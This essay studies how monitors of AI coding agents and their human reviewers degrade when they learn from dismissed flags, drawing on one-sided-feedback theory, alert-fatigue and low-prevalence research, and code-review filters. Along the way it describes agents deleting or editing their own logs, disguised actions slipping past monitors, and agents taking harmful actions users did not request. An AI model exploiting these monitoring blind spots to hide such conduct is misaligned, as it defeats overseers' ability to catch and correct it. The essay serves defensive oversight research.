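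Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, prove that no program can avoid this square-root growth when a single unknown type is harmful. If every type but one were harmful, a program could flag everything and make only one mistake. AI monitoring is more like the first case, because harm is rare. Raman and colleagues also find that, in general, when one of the rules available to the program is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes over *T* items either stays constant, grows like √*T*, or grows in proportion to *T*.

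Square-root growth is tolerable, because mistakes become rarer as a share of all items: 1,000 in a million is 0.1%, and 10,000 in 100 million is 0.01%. More data does help a program that spends some of its reviews on items it would otherwise have left alone. Raman and colleagues also give the price of Helmbold and colleagues' original method. If a program with full feedback would make at most *M*₊ false positives and *M*₋ misses, the converted program makes on average at most

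*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes. If both limits are 10 and there are a million items, that comes to about 6,300 mistakes instead of 20.

Chase and Mehalel (2025) prove in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that the tasting does not have to be random, but that a program makes more mistakes without randomness. The difference is largest when even the best available rule is sometimes wrong. With a million items and a best rule that errs 1,000 times, the program makes around 2,000 mistakes with random tasting and 32,000 without it, if we ignore constants and logarithms.

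The most recent result is from *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, November 2026), in which the program chooses the order of the items, as a developer could with a week of stored transcripts. This adds a fourth possible outcome, in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. By the paper's criteria, though, mistakes in the search for one unknown harmful type still grow as roughly the square root of the number of items, because choosing the order doesn't help if nothing indicates where to start.

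### How a program stops looking

A program that retrains on the labels it receives can go permanently wrong even if every label is accurate on average. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies this problem with bank lending as the main example. In the paper, a "positive prediction" is whichever decision reveals the label, so its meaning varies by field. A loan to a good customer therefore corresponds to a flag on a harmful item. The wearable health device example in *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* maps onto flagging more naturally.

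| Setting | Decision that reveals the label | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approve the loan | Whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
| Spam filtering | Deliver the email | Whether an email in the spam folder was legitimate |
| Wearable health device | Tell the wearer to see a doctor | Whether a wearer who got no alert was ill |
| AI monitoring | Flag the item | Whether an unflagged item was harmful |

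In AI terms, their model works as follows. Each item has a list of features, *x*. Its true average severity is μ(*x*·β\*), where β\* is a list of unknown weights and μ is a known increasing function. The program estimates the weights as β̂ and flags the item if the estimated severity is above a cutoff *c*. Jiang and colleagues define the one-sided loss on an item as

|μ(*x*·β\*) − *c*| if the decision was wrong, and 0 if it was right.

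Suppose reviewers rate severity from 0 to 10 and the cutoff is 5. If the program fails to flag an item whose true severity is 9, the loss is 4. If the missed item's true severity is 5.1, the loss is only 0.1. If the program flags an item whose true severity is 2, the loss is 3.

The greedy learner is the obvious way to run such a program. It fits the weights to all the labels so far, flags every item it estimates to be above the cutoff, then refits with the new labels. Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows how this can fail. Suppose one item in ten is an agent editing its own logs, which shares no features with the other items. The true average severity of these log edits is 5.1, so the program should flag them. Individual ratings vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1, and the program starts with 25 rated examples.

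The average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so there is a 31% chance that it is below 5. If it is, the program stops flagging log edits and gets no more ratings of them. Ratings of other items can't correct the estimate, because those items share no features with log edits. Over a million items, the program misses 100,000 log edits, for a total loss of 10,000, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of items.

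An estimate that is too high corrects itself. If the true average were 4.9 and the estimate 5.1, the program would flag log edits, get more ratings, and lower its estimate. The errors that last are therefore misses. In the weekly update rule, θ rises, but here the cutoff stays fixed and the estimate for a whole group of items drops below it.

The theorem applies to groups close to the cutoff. If log edits had an average severity of 6, the chance that 25 ratings averaged below 5 would be less than one in a million, so the theorem is no reason to think that a greedy program will come to underestimate blatant harm it already has ratings for. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the starting examples cover every kind of item. A new way of evading oversight would not be among them, and the program's first estimate of its severity could be far too low.

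### A bonus for uncertainty

Jiang and colleagues propose giving uncertain items the benefit of the doubt. Their program flags an item if

μ(*x*·β̂) + ρ√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*) > *c*

The matrix *A* summarises the features of all the items labelled so far. The square root is large for an item unlike the labelled ones and small for a familiar one. The parameter ρ sets the size of the bonus. Log edits share no features with other items, so the square root for them is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of rated log edits.

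Suppose ρ is 2 (chosen for easy arithmetic) and the first 25 ratings average 4.9. The bonus is 0.4, so the total is 5.3 and the program keeps flagging log edits. The bonus shrinks as ratings come in. If the estimate stayed at 4.9, the program would stop flagging them after 400 ratings, but by then an estimate that low would be four standard errors below the true value of 5.1. A type of item with a severity of 2 would usually get only a rating or two before the program stopped flagging it, so the extra reviews go mostly to items whose status is in doubt.

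Jiang and colleagues compare this adaptive rule with a passive learner, which labels everything during an initial period, picks the best rule and never updates it. They guarantee that the passive learner's total loss over *T* rounds grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3). Dividing by *T* gives an average loss of about 1/*T*^(1/3), so reaching an average loss of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds. The adaptive rule's total loss grows like √*T*, so it takes about 1/ε² rounds to reach the same average loss.

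| Target average loss, ε | Passive learner | Adaptive rule | Greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 rounds | 100 rounds | May never reach it |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | May never reach it |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their growth from row to row is meaningful. They are also upper limits, so the passive learner could do better in practice. But its guarantee requires the traffic to stay the same, which is unlikely when the AI agents change with each new model. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* uses nearly the same adaptive rule and proves that the total loss grows far more slowly, like the square of log *T*, if no item's true probability is close to the cutoff.

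Jiang and colleagues also tested the rule on ten public datasets, including records of bank marketing, credit and reoffending, by hiding the label whenever a program predicted negative. The adaptive rule had a lower loss than the greedy learner in 37 of 40 comparisons. On data about customers leaving a company, the loss fell from 47 to 15 with one statistical model and from 61 to 35 with another, but on some datasets the results hardly differed.

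The adaptive rule had easier conditions in these tests than it would have in AI monitoring. Jiang and colleagues tuned the strength of its bonus for the best result, whereas the greedy learner had nothing to tune. They also set the cutoffs so that 30% or 50% of the items were above them. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so a program trained on their flags would get labels for a much smaller share of the traffic.

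### When the greedy approach is enough

Exploration uses up labels and is sometimes unnecessary. Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, tested several methods for problems such as spam filtering, where users never look in the spam folder. He found that Helmbold and colleagues' method could use more labels than it needed, and that unmodified margin-based learners, which acted only on their current estimates, could do significantly better.

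But Sculley also found that one-sided feedback can severely impair some greedy programs, such as the Perceptron, an early learning algorithm that updates only after a mistake. If it gets labels only for its positive predictions, the only mistakes it can learn from are false positives, so every update makes it less likely to predict positive, much as raising a threshold after each dismissal would. A margin-based learner also updates after narrowly correct predictions, and when such a prediction is positive, the update makes it more likely to predict positive.

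Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a program that repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the result of the option it chose. They prove that with two options, greedy learning, which always picks the option that currently looks best, does about as well as any method if the cases are varied enough. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that however the program's estimates divide the cases between the options, the cases on each side still vary in every feature. The program then gets enough information without deliberately trying options that look worse. They also cite a study of 524 datasets in which the greedy method beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400.

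The log edits violate this condition. Once the program stops flagging them, the items it still flags share none of their features. Bastani and colleagues' theorem also doesn't transfer directly to monitors, because both options in the theorem return a result, while leaving an item unflagged returns none. The intuition is still useful. Spam has to sell something, so a new spam email probably shares many words with emails that users have already seen. Careless mistakes by AI agents may similarly share features with actions that reviewers have already rated. But a deliberately disguised action might have little in common with anything they have rated, and no published measurement appears to settle how often that happens.

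Bastani and colleagues suggest that a developer who doesn't know which situation they are in start greedily and run a statistical test on the data as it arrives. Their Greedy-First algorithm begins to explore only when the test indicates that an option hasn't been tried on varied enough cases. The test can only use features that the program records, so it would miss a disguise that those features don't capture.

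### Exploring with dismissals

All these remedies assume that a reviewer who examines an item gives its true label, or at least one whose errors average out to zero. Dismissals violate that assumption because their errors all go in one direction. In the log-edit example, 25 honest ratings average 5.1. If reviewers can now only dismiss, and the program records each dismissal as a severity of 0, three dismissals lower the estimate to about 4.55 and the bonus to 0.38. The total is then below 5, so the program stops flagging log edits. Without the bonus, it would have stopped after one dismissal, so the bonus added two reviews but did not prevent the error.

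Grant and Leslie describe a standard classification of such problems as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless, according to how fast the unavoidable loss grows. Apple tasting is easy, with a loss that grows like √*T*. But if reviewers close every flag the same way, whether or not the item was harmful, then neither flagging an item nor leaving it alone reveals anything about it. The problem becomes hopeless, and the loss grows in proportion to *T*.

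Most real pipelines are probably in between, with reviewers who uphold some flags on harmful items and dismiss others. Raman and colleagues prove guarantees that cover wrong labels, but they measure success against the labels the program receives. A program trained on dismissals could meet such a guarantee by accurately predicting what reviewers dismiss, including duplicates, planted tests and flags that nobody read. According to *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008), spam filters that were nearly perfect with accurate labels did worse when users' reports contained errors. A developer who adds a random sample of unflagged items to the review queue therefore also has to give reviewers a way to record that an item was harmful.

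## How does a stream of mostly harmless flags change the reviewers?

Even a reviewer who can record that an item was harmful may do so less readily after a thousand harmless flags than after ten. The verdicts would then change even if the monitor and the agents stayed the same. Most of the evidence on this comes from hospitals and psychology laboratories, but in 2026 Anthropic reported a large experiment on people supervising a coding agent.

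### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Approving one of these prompts is like dismissing a flag, and most prompts, like most flags, concern harmless actions. For the experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

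Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A decline like that would make reviewers' verdicts misleading. At θ = 2.0, the hypothetical monitor from earlier produces 275 flags a week, 50 of them harmful. Reviewers who caught 17% of the harmful ones would uphold eight or nine, and reviewers who caught 5% would uphold two or three. If the developer took those verdicts as correct, the monitor's precision would appear to fall from 3% to 1%, although it stayed at 18%.

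The decline is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group, or whether the swap came at a random moment. If hasty people get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among the late cases. A less likely explanation is that the late commands were harder to recognise, because Anthropic's automated classifier blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate however long the session had lasted.

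The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the classifier by default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. A programmer trying to finish a task also has a different job from a reviewer assigned to read flags. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often reviewers at AI companies catch real problems.

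Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety pipeline had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but Anthropic didn't assign users to modes at random, and the comparison leaves out every session the pipeline didn't flag.

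### Rejecting 3% of commands and 39% of plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Some users also save rules that approve commands automatically.

Both percentages measure how often users rejected commands or plans, not how often users were wrong, because nobody determined which commands and plans deserved rejection. If 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect user who rejects only those 30 has the same 3% rejection rate as a careless user who rejects 30 harmless commands and approves all the dangerous ones. A user may also reject a plan because they want a different design.

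The contrast shows that people who approve nearly every command don't approve everything the agent proposes. Perhaps they read plans more closely because plans come up less often and concern what they want done. If so, reviewers might also read more closely if they were given a short account of what an agent was trying to do instead of a list of its commands, but Anthropic didn't test that.

### Repeated alerts in hospitals

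Hospital and clinic software warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations and reminds them of vaccinations and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinicians in earlier studies overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The paper's own study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

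Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians can't pick out the useful alerts among too many useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which any alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference. The study was observational, so the extra reminders may not have caused the lower acceptance, but the pattern held after adjustment for how ill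 the patients were.

Ancker and colleagues found little evidence of desensitisation. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already got more than 4,000 reminders a year may have been responding to so few that their response rate could not fall much further. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

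Repeats matter for AI monitoring because one persistent agent can produce many flags about the same problem. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time also overrode 88% of its later repeats for that patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. A clinician who has already considered a warning has good reason to close its repeats quickly. But a reviewer who closes the flag on an agent's fifth workaround just as quickly could miss that this workaround was more serious than the first four.

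Ancker and colleagues note that many overrides are appropriate because clinicians know things about their patients that the record leaves out, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. Their study did not judge individual overrides, but they cite better evidence of harm from a chart review in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The only factor associated with an inappropriate override was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

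Override rates can also improve without anyone paying more attention. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose the pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. They would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, even if they treated each of those alerts as before.

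Other hospital research links heavy alerting to less attention, though much of it relies on self-reports. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, 30 of 48 studies of alerting found mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff switched alarms off. Staff also dismiss alerts for reasons unrelated to fatigue. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that an alert appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

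### A reviewer's own threshold

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, and traces the modern research to a 2005 paper by Wolfe and colleagues. This effect, rather than tiredness, may have affected Anthropic's testers, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has also learned that dangerous ones hardly ever come up.

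Reviewers have a threshold of their own, in the sense that they need a certain amount of evidence before they uphold a flag. Signal detection theory calls this the criterion, *c*. It is separate from sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well a reviewer can tell harmful items from harmless ones:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of harmful flags that the reviewer upholds, and *F* is the same share for harmless flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is 1. A reviewer who upholds 84% of harmful flags and 16% of harmless ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If they demand more evidence, they might uphold only 58% of harmful flags and 4% of harmless ones. Their *d′* is still about 2, but *c* has risen to about 0.8.

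The table applies this to the invented monitor's 275 weekly flags, 18% of which are harmful in every row.

| Reviewers | Harmful flags upheld (of 50) | Harmless flags upheld (of 225) | Share of flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 42 | 36 | 28% |
| Demand more evidence (*c* = 0.8) | 29 | 8 | 13% |
| Neutral, but close half the flags unread | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Readier to see harm (*c* = −0.5) | 47 | 69 | 42% |

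Reviewers who demand more evidence and reviewers who close half the flags unread would leave nearly identical records, but they need different remedies. Sending fewer flags might help reviewers who skip some for lack of time, but it would not necessarily change how much evidence the more demanding reviewers require. Under the weekly update rule described earlier, θ would rise more than four times as fast with reviewers who demand more evidence as with reviewers who are more ready to see harm.

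Laboratory evidence supports a change in the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, in which people searched for the same kind of target when it was common (in about half the trials) and when it was rare. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true effect may be smaller, because the biggest shifts tended to come from small studies, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

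Experienced professionals show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed mammographers the same cancer cases in two settings. The mammographers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set with many cancers, according to a summary of the research titled *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

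The effects of rarity and inattention may be hard to separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that wandering attention was the main reason people missed the rare ones. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) describes evidence that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. A reviewer who did this could miss a harmful action near the end of a long transcript.

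Reviewers see only what the monitor flags, so how rare harmful items are in their queue depends on the monitor's precision. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives a similar example from mammography, where cancer might be present in 0.5% of screening images but is much more common among images referred to a radiologist after a suspicious screening. When a developer raises θ, harmful items make up a larger share of the queue, so reviewers may get better at recognising them even though the monitor sends fewer.

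### When the category widens instead

Rarity can also push people the other way. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which people counted more things as examples of a category when clear examples became scarce. Participants in the first experiment judged 1,000 dots, one at a time, as blue or not blue. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purple dots blue. They still did this when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

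The last experiment is closer to reviewing AI agents. Levari and colleagues asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, the share fell in steps from a third to about 4%. The students who saw fewer unethical proposals over time became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching, while the standards of those who saw a constant share stayed the same.

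If reviewers of AI agents behaved like those students, a drop in serious misbehaviour would lead them to uphold flags for minor rule-breaking that they used to dismiss. The share of flags they upheld could then stay the same even as the agents improved, and a developer might conclude that the agents were no better because the reviewers had become stricter.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) brought the two lines of research together in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They had people judge dots while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%, once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

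Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are answering "no" more often, and compensate with more "yes" answers, whereas people with feedback can see their mistakes. When targets are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so people with feedback answer "yes" less often.

Most flag reviewers probably don't find out whether each dismissal was right, which would favour a wider category of what counts as harmful. But Caruso and colleagues describe recent search experiments, on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, in which withholding feedback removed the bias towards "no" without reliably producing a bias towards "yes". Transcript reviewers have to search for the suspicious action and then decide whether it was harmful, so they could overlook more of the well-hidden problems while becoming stricter about visible borderline ones. No study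 appears to have tested this on AI transcripts.

The feedback reviewers do get may be one-sided. A reviewer who wrongly pauses an agent will probably get a complaint from its owner within the hour, but one who wrongly dismisses a flag may never hear about it. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, hearing only about false alarms should make reviewers less willing to uphold flags. The effect might also last. In a second experiment that used shapes instead of colours, people who had the feedback condition first kept a high criterion after the feedback stopped.

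### Retraining with frequent targets

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback, placed between long periods with rare targets and no feedback. The burst also increased false alarms, as expected if it lowered the criterion without improving sensitivity.

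Wolfe and colleagues later tested the method on newly trained airport screeners, who checked five sets of X-rayed bags, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

A developer could give flag reviewers a similar session of mostly harmful examples with immediate answers. Reviewers would probably uphold a larger share of flags afterwards, even if the monitor's precision had not changed, so a developer who uses their verdicts to set θ would need to record when each session took place. The examples also have to resemble what reviewers will face. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through the task, with feedback after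 each response, reduced the effect, but people improved most on the targets they had practised most. Practising on examples of deleted files might do little to help a reviewer notice sabotage hidden in code.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If harmful items make up a smaller share of the queue at a low θ, flagging more items may not help reviewers catch more harmful ones. At θ = 1.5 the invented monitor flags 69 of the 100 harmful items each week, and at θ = 2.0 it flags 50. If reviewers missed 40% of the flagged harmful items at the lower threshold and 16% at the higher one (figures chosen for illustration), they would catch about 41 and 42 respectively.

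In the simulation by Turan mentioned earlier, a similar trade-off comes from fatigue. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they catch a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews they have already done, ℓ:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If the reviewer's capacity, *C*, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% after 50 reviews and 20% after 65, where it stays. The formula has no term for rest, so the reviewer never recovers.

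Dangerous actions can get through because the monitor allowed them or because the reviewer was too tired to catch them. Turan varied θ and counted both kinds of misses.

| Reviewer's capacity, *C* | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

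Sending everything to the reviewer is worse because the harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. But this result depends on the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer stayed 100% reliable over any number of reviews, sending everything would let no dangerous actions through.

The results also rest on only 125 actions, of which Turan labeled 83, about two thirds, as dangerous. In a real queue where nearly every flag is harmless, the reviewer would tire while catching far fewer dangerous actions, so the safest share could be very different from 64% or 72%.

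Turan acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a reviewer starts out perfect, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, less than the 20% that Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. The tasks differ too much for Anthropic's figures to replace his, but they make it hard to justify starting the curve at 100%. Measuring the curve would mean placing known dangerous items at random points in reviewers' queues and following the same people over many sessions.

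### Different reviewers, different labels

Verdicts can also change because a different person is giving them. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the observed agreement *P* with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

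κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so these reviewers were about halfway between the two. On a similar measure for pairs, the cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but the cautious and pragmatic ones reached only 0.42. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

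Judging the same actions, the pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. If each had dismissed the actions they called safe, their dismissal rates would have been 70% and 36%. Because a language model played all three reviewers, these figures show how much instructions can change verdicts, but not how much human reviewers disagree.

Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%. Nurse practitioners were still more than four times as likely to accept an alert after the study adjusted for factors such as the patients' illnesses and the share of repeated alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely on the software more because they have less training in pharmacology. An AI company that moved flag review from security engineers to general support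 staff might see a similar jump in upheld flags, even if its monitor and agents stayed the same.

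## What happened in systems that learned from dismissals?

Several companies already use negative reactions to reduce the number of alerts, and four have described how. Their systems comment on pull requests (proposed changes to a program that other programmers review before merging) rather than watch AI agents for misbehaviour. The evidence is therefore indirect, but the two settings are closely similar because in both an automated system flags a possible problem and a busy person either acts on it or doesn't.

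Greptile and Cursor sell AI code reviewers. Daksh, Greptile's co-founder, described its filter in a December 2024 talk, and Zhao described Cursor's in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. Atlassian has published an account of the filter on its own AI reviewer. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's system, which mostly runs simpler, conventional checks.

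| System | Signal collected | Rule | Reported result | Misses measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | Votes on comments, and whether the author addressed them | Block comments that resemble ones the team voted down | Share acted on rose from 19% to over 55% in two weeks | None reported |
| Atlassian | Whether the author changed the line in question | Post only comments that a classifier scores above a threshold | Share acted on reached 40% to 45% | None reported |
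| Cursor | Reactions, replies and human reviewers' own comments | Write new rules, keep the useful ones and disable the rest | Share acted on rose from 52% to nearly 80% | No rate, but human comments can reveal some |
| Google | Clicks on "Please fix" and "Not useful" | Disable a check if "Not useful" clicks pass 10% | 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, against 5,000 for "Please fix" | None reported |

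The share of comments that authors act on counts only comments the system posted, so it is closer to precision than to recall. Zhao attributes Cursor's rise to earlier work, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules helped.

### Three thumbs down

Greptile's customers complained that it commented too much. It might leave ten comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and the author would start ignoring all of them. When the company sorted the comments, about 19% were good, 2% were wrong and 79% were nits, which were correct but which the developer didn't care about.

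Daksh's team first told the language model to leave fewer nits, but it then left fewer critical comments too. Next they had a model rate the severity of each comment from 1 to 10 and dropped those below 7, but the ratings were nearly random.

The version that worked learns from each team's reactions. It converts every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares new comments with old ones. It blocks a new comment that closely resembles at least three that developers voted down, unless it also resembles three that they voted up.

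The vendor reported this gain itself, but a competitor's data makes it plausible. Zhao found that authors had addressed 63% of Greptile's comments in public projects. But neither number measures how many good comments the filter blocked. Of 100 original comments, 19 were good. If the filter blocks 66 of the other 81 and none of the good ones, authors act on 19 of the remaining 34, or 56%. If it blocks 74 of the others and ten of the good ones, they act on 9 of the remaining 16, which is also 56%.

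A few early votes can also permanently decide whether the rule blocks a type of comment. Once three downvotes block a type, developers stop seeing it and can't vote it up. If three upvotes come first, the filter never blocks it. Suppose all comments of one type resemble each other and every comment gets a vote. The filter then has an 84% chance of permanently blocking a type that developers find useful 30% of the time, and a 6% chance of blocking one that they find useful 80% of the time.

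Missing some style advice does a programming team little harm. But an AI monitor with the same rule might stop flagging deleted temporary files after three dismissals, and then fail to flag an agent that deleted the log of its own actions, because the descriptions of the two deletions are so similar.

### What an ignored comment means

Developers may leave an AI review comment unresolved for reasons other than its being wrong. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 470 discussions of unresolved AI review comments. Developers called the comment incorrect in only 67 of them. In 112 they explained that the code was that way on purpose, in 25 they postponed the suggestion, and in 114 they had accepted it without marking it resolved. This gives reason to doubt Zhao's inference that when developers resolved 52% of the bugs Cursor's reviewer reported, the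 rest were false positives. However, about 93% of unresolved comments got no reply, and the reasons for leaving those unresolved could be different.

The choice of measure can change which tool looks better. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked it so, and found that 73% of GitHub Copilot's comments and 67% of Cursor's were resolved. Zhao had a language model judge whether the merged code addressed each comment, and found that it did for 47% of Copilot's comments and 78% of Cursor's. The two studies also used different projects, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns against treating these measures as interchangeable, since applying an edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem are three different outcomes.

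Whether people act on a comment also depends on how it is written. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools and found that concise comments and comments with code snippets were more likely to lead to changes. A filter trained on which comments people act on could therefore learn to favour problems that fit in a snippet. Similarly, a monitor trained on upheld flags might learn to favour misbehaviour that is easy to explain in a sentence.

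Explicit votes avoid some of this ambiguity, but people rarely vote. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports on AutoCommenter, an AI reviewer at Google. Developers gave explicit feedback on about 10% of its comments during code review and about 2% of those in their code editors. By comparing versions of the code, the researchers estimated that developers had resolved about 40% of the review comments. A system that learned only from votes would learn nothing from most of the comments that developers resolved.

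### A threshold that slipped

Atlassian's filter most resembles a monitor with a threshold θ. A small language model reads the text of each proposed comment and scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the author is to change the code in response. The company chose the threshold by testing different versions on live users.

When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a limited set of projects to all of its own, the share of comments that authors acted on fell from about 40% to 33%. The company retrained the model on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000, and the share recovered. The filter had lost calibration as its traffic changed, and ordinary feedback was enough to repair it.

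But the feedback could reveal this kind of loss. If the model had instead begun to reject good comments about unfamiliar code, the share of comments acted on might have stayed at 40%. Code authors can't respond to comments they never see, so if the filter was already running in the new projects, the retraining data left out the comments it had rejected there. Atlassian acknowledges that its earlier, simpler filters gave up recall to gain precision, but doesn't report either filter's recall.

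Atlassian also estimates that its engineers act on only about 45% of comments from human colleagues, so an AI reviewer may be doing about as well as a person if engineers act on half of its comments.

### When someone reads the complaint

Google's rule is harsher than the others because it can switch off an entire check. Sadowski and colleagues justify this with the idea of an "effective false positive", any warning that developers see and don't act on. A warning that identifies a real fault still counts as a false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and moves on.

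The team rarely disabled a check for good, because each click on "Not useful" also files a report with the people who maintain the check. One check warned programmers when they passed too many arguments to a function that fills values into a text template. About once a week, somebody reported that it had miscounted. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and these programmers were using others. The maintainers rewrote the warning to explain this, and the reports stopped. A rule that automatically counted those clicks against the check would have penalised a correct check for a badly worded warning.

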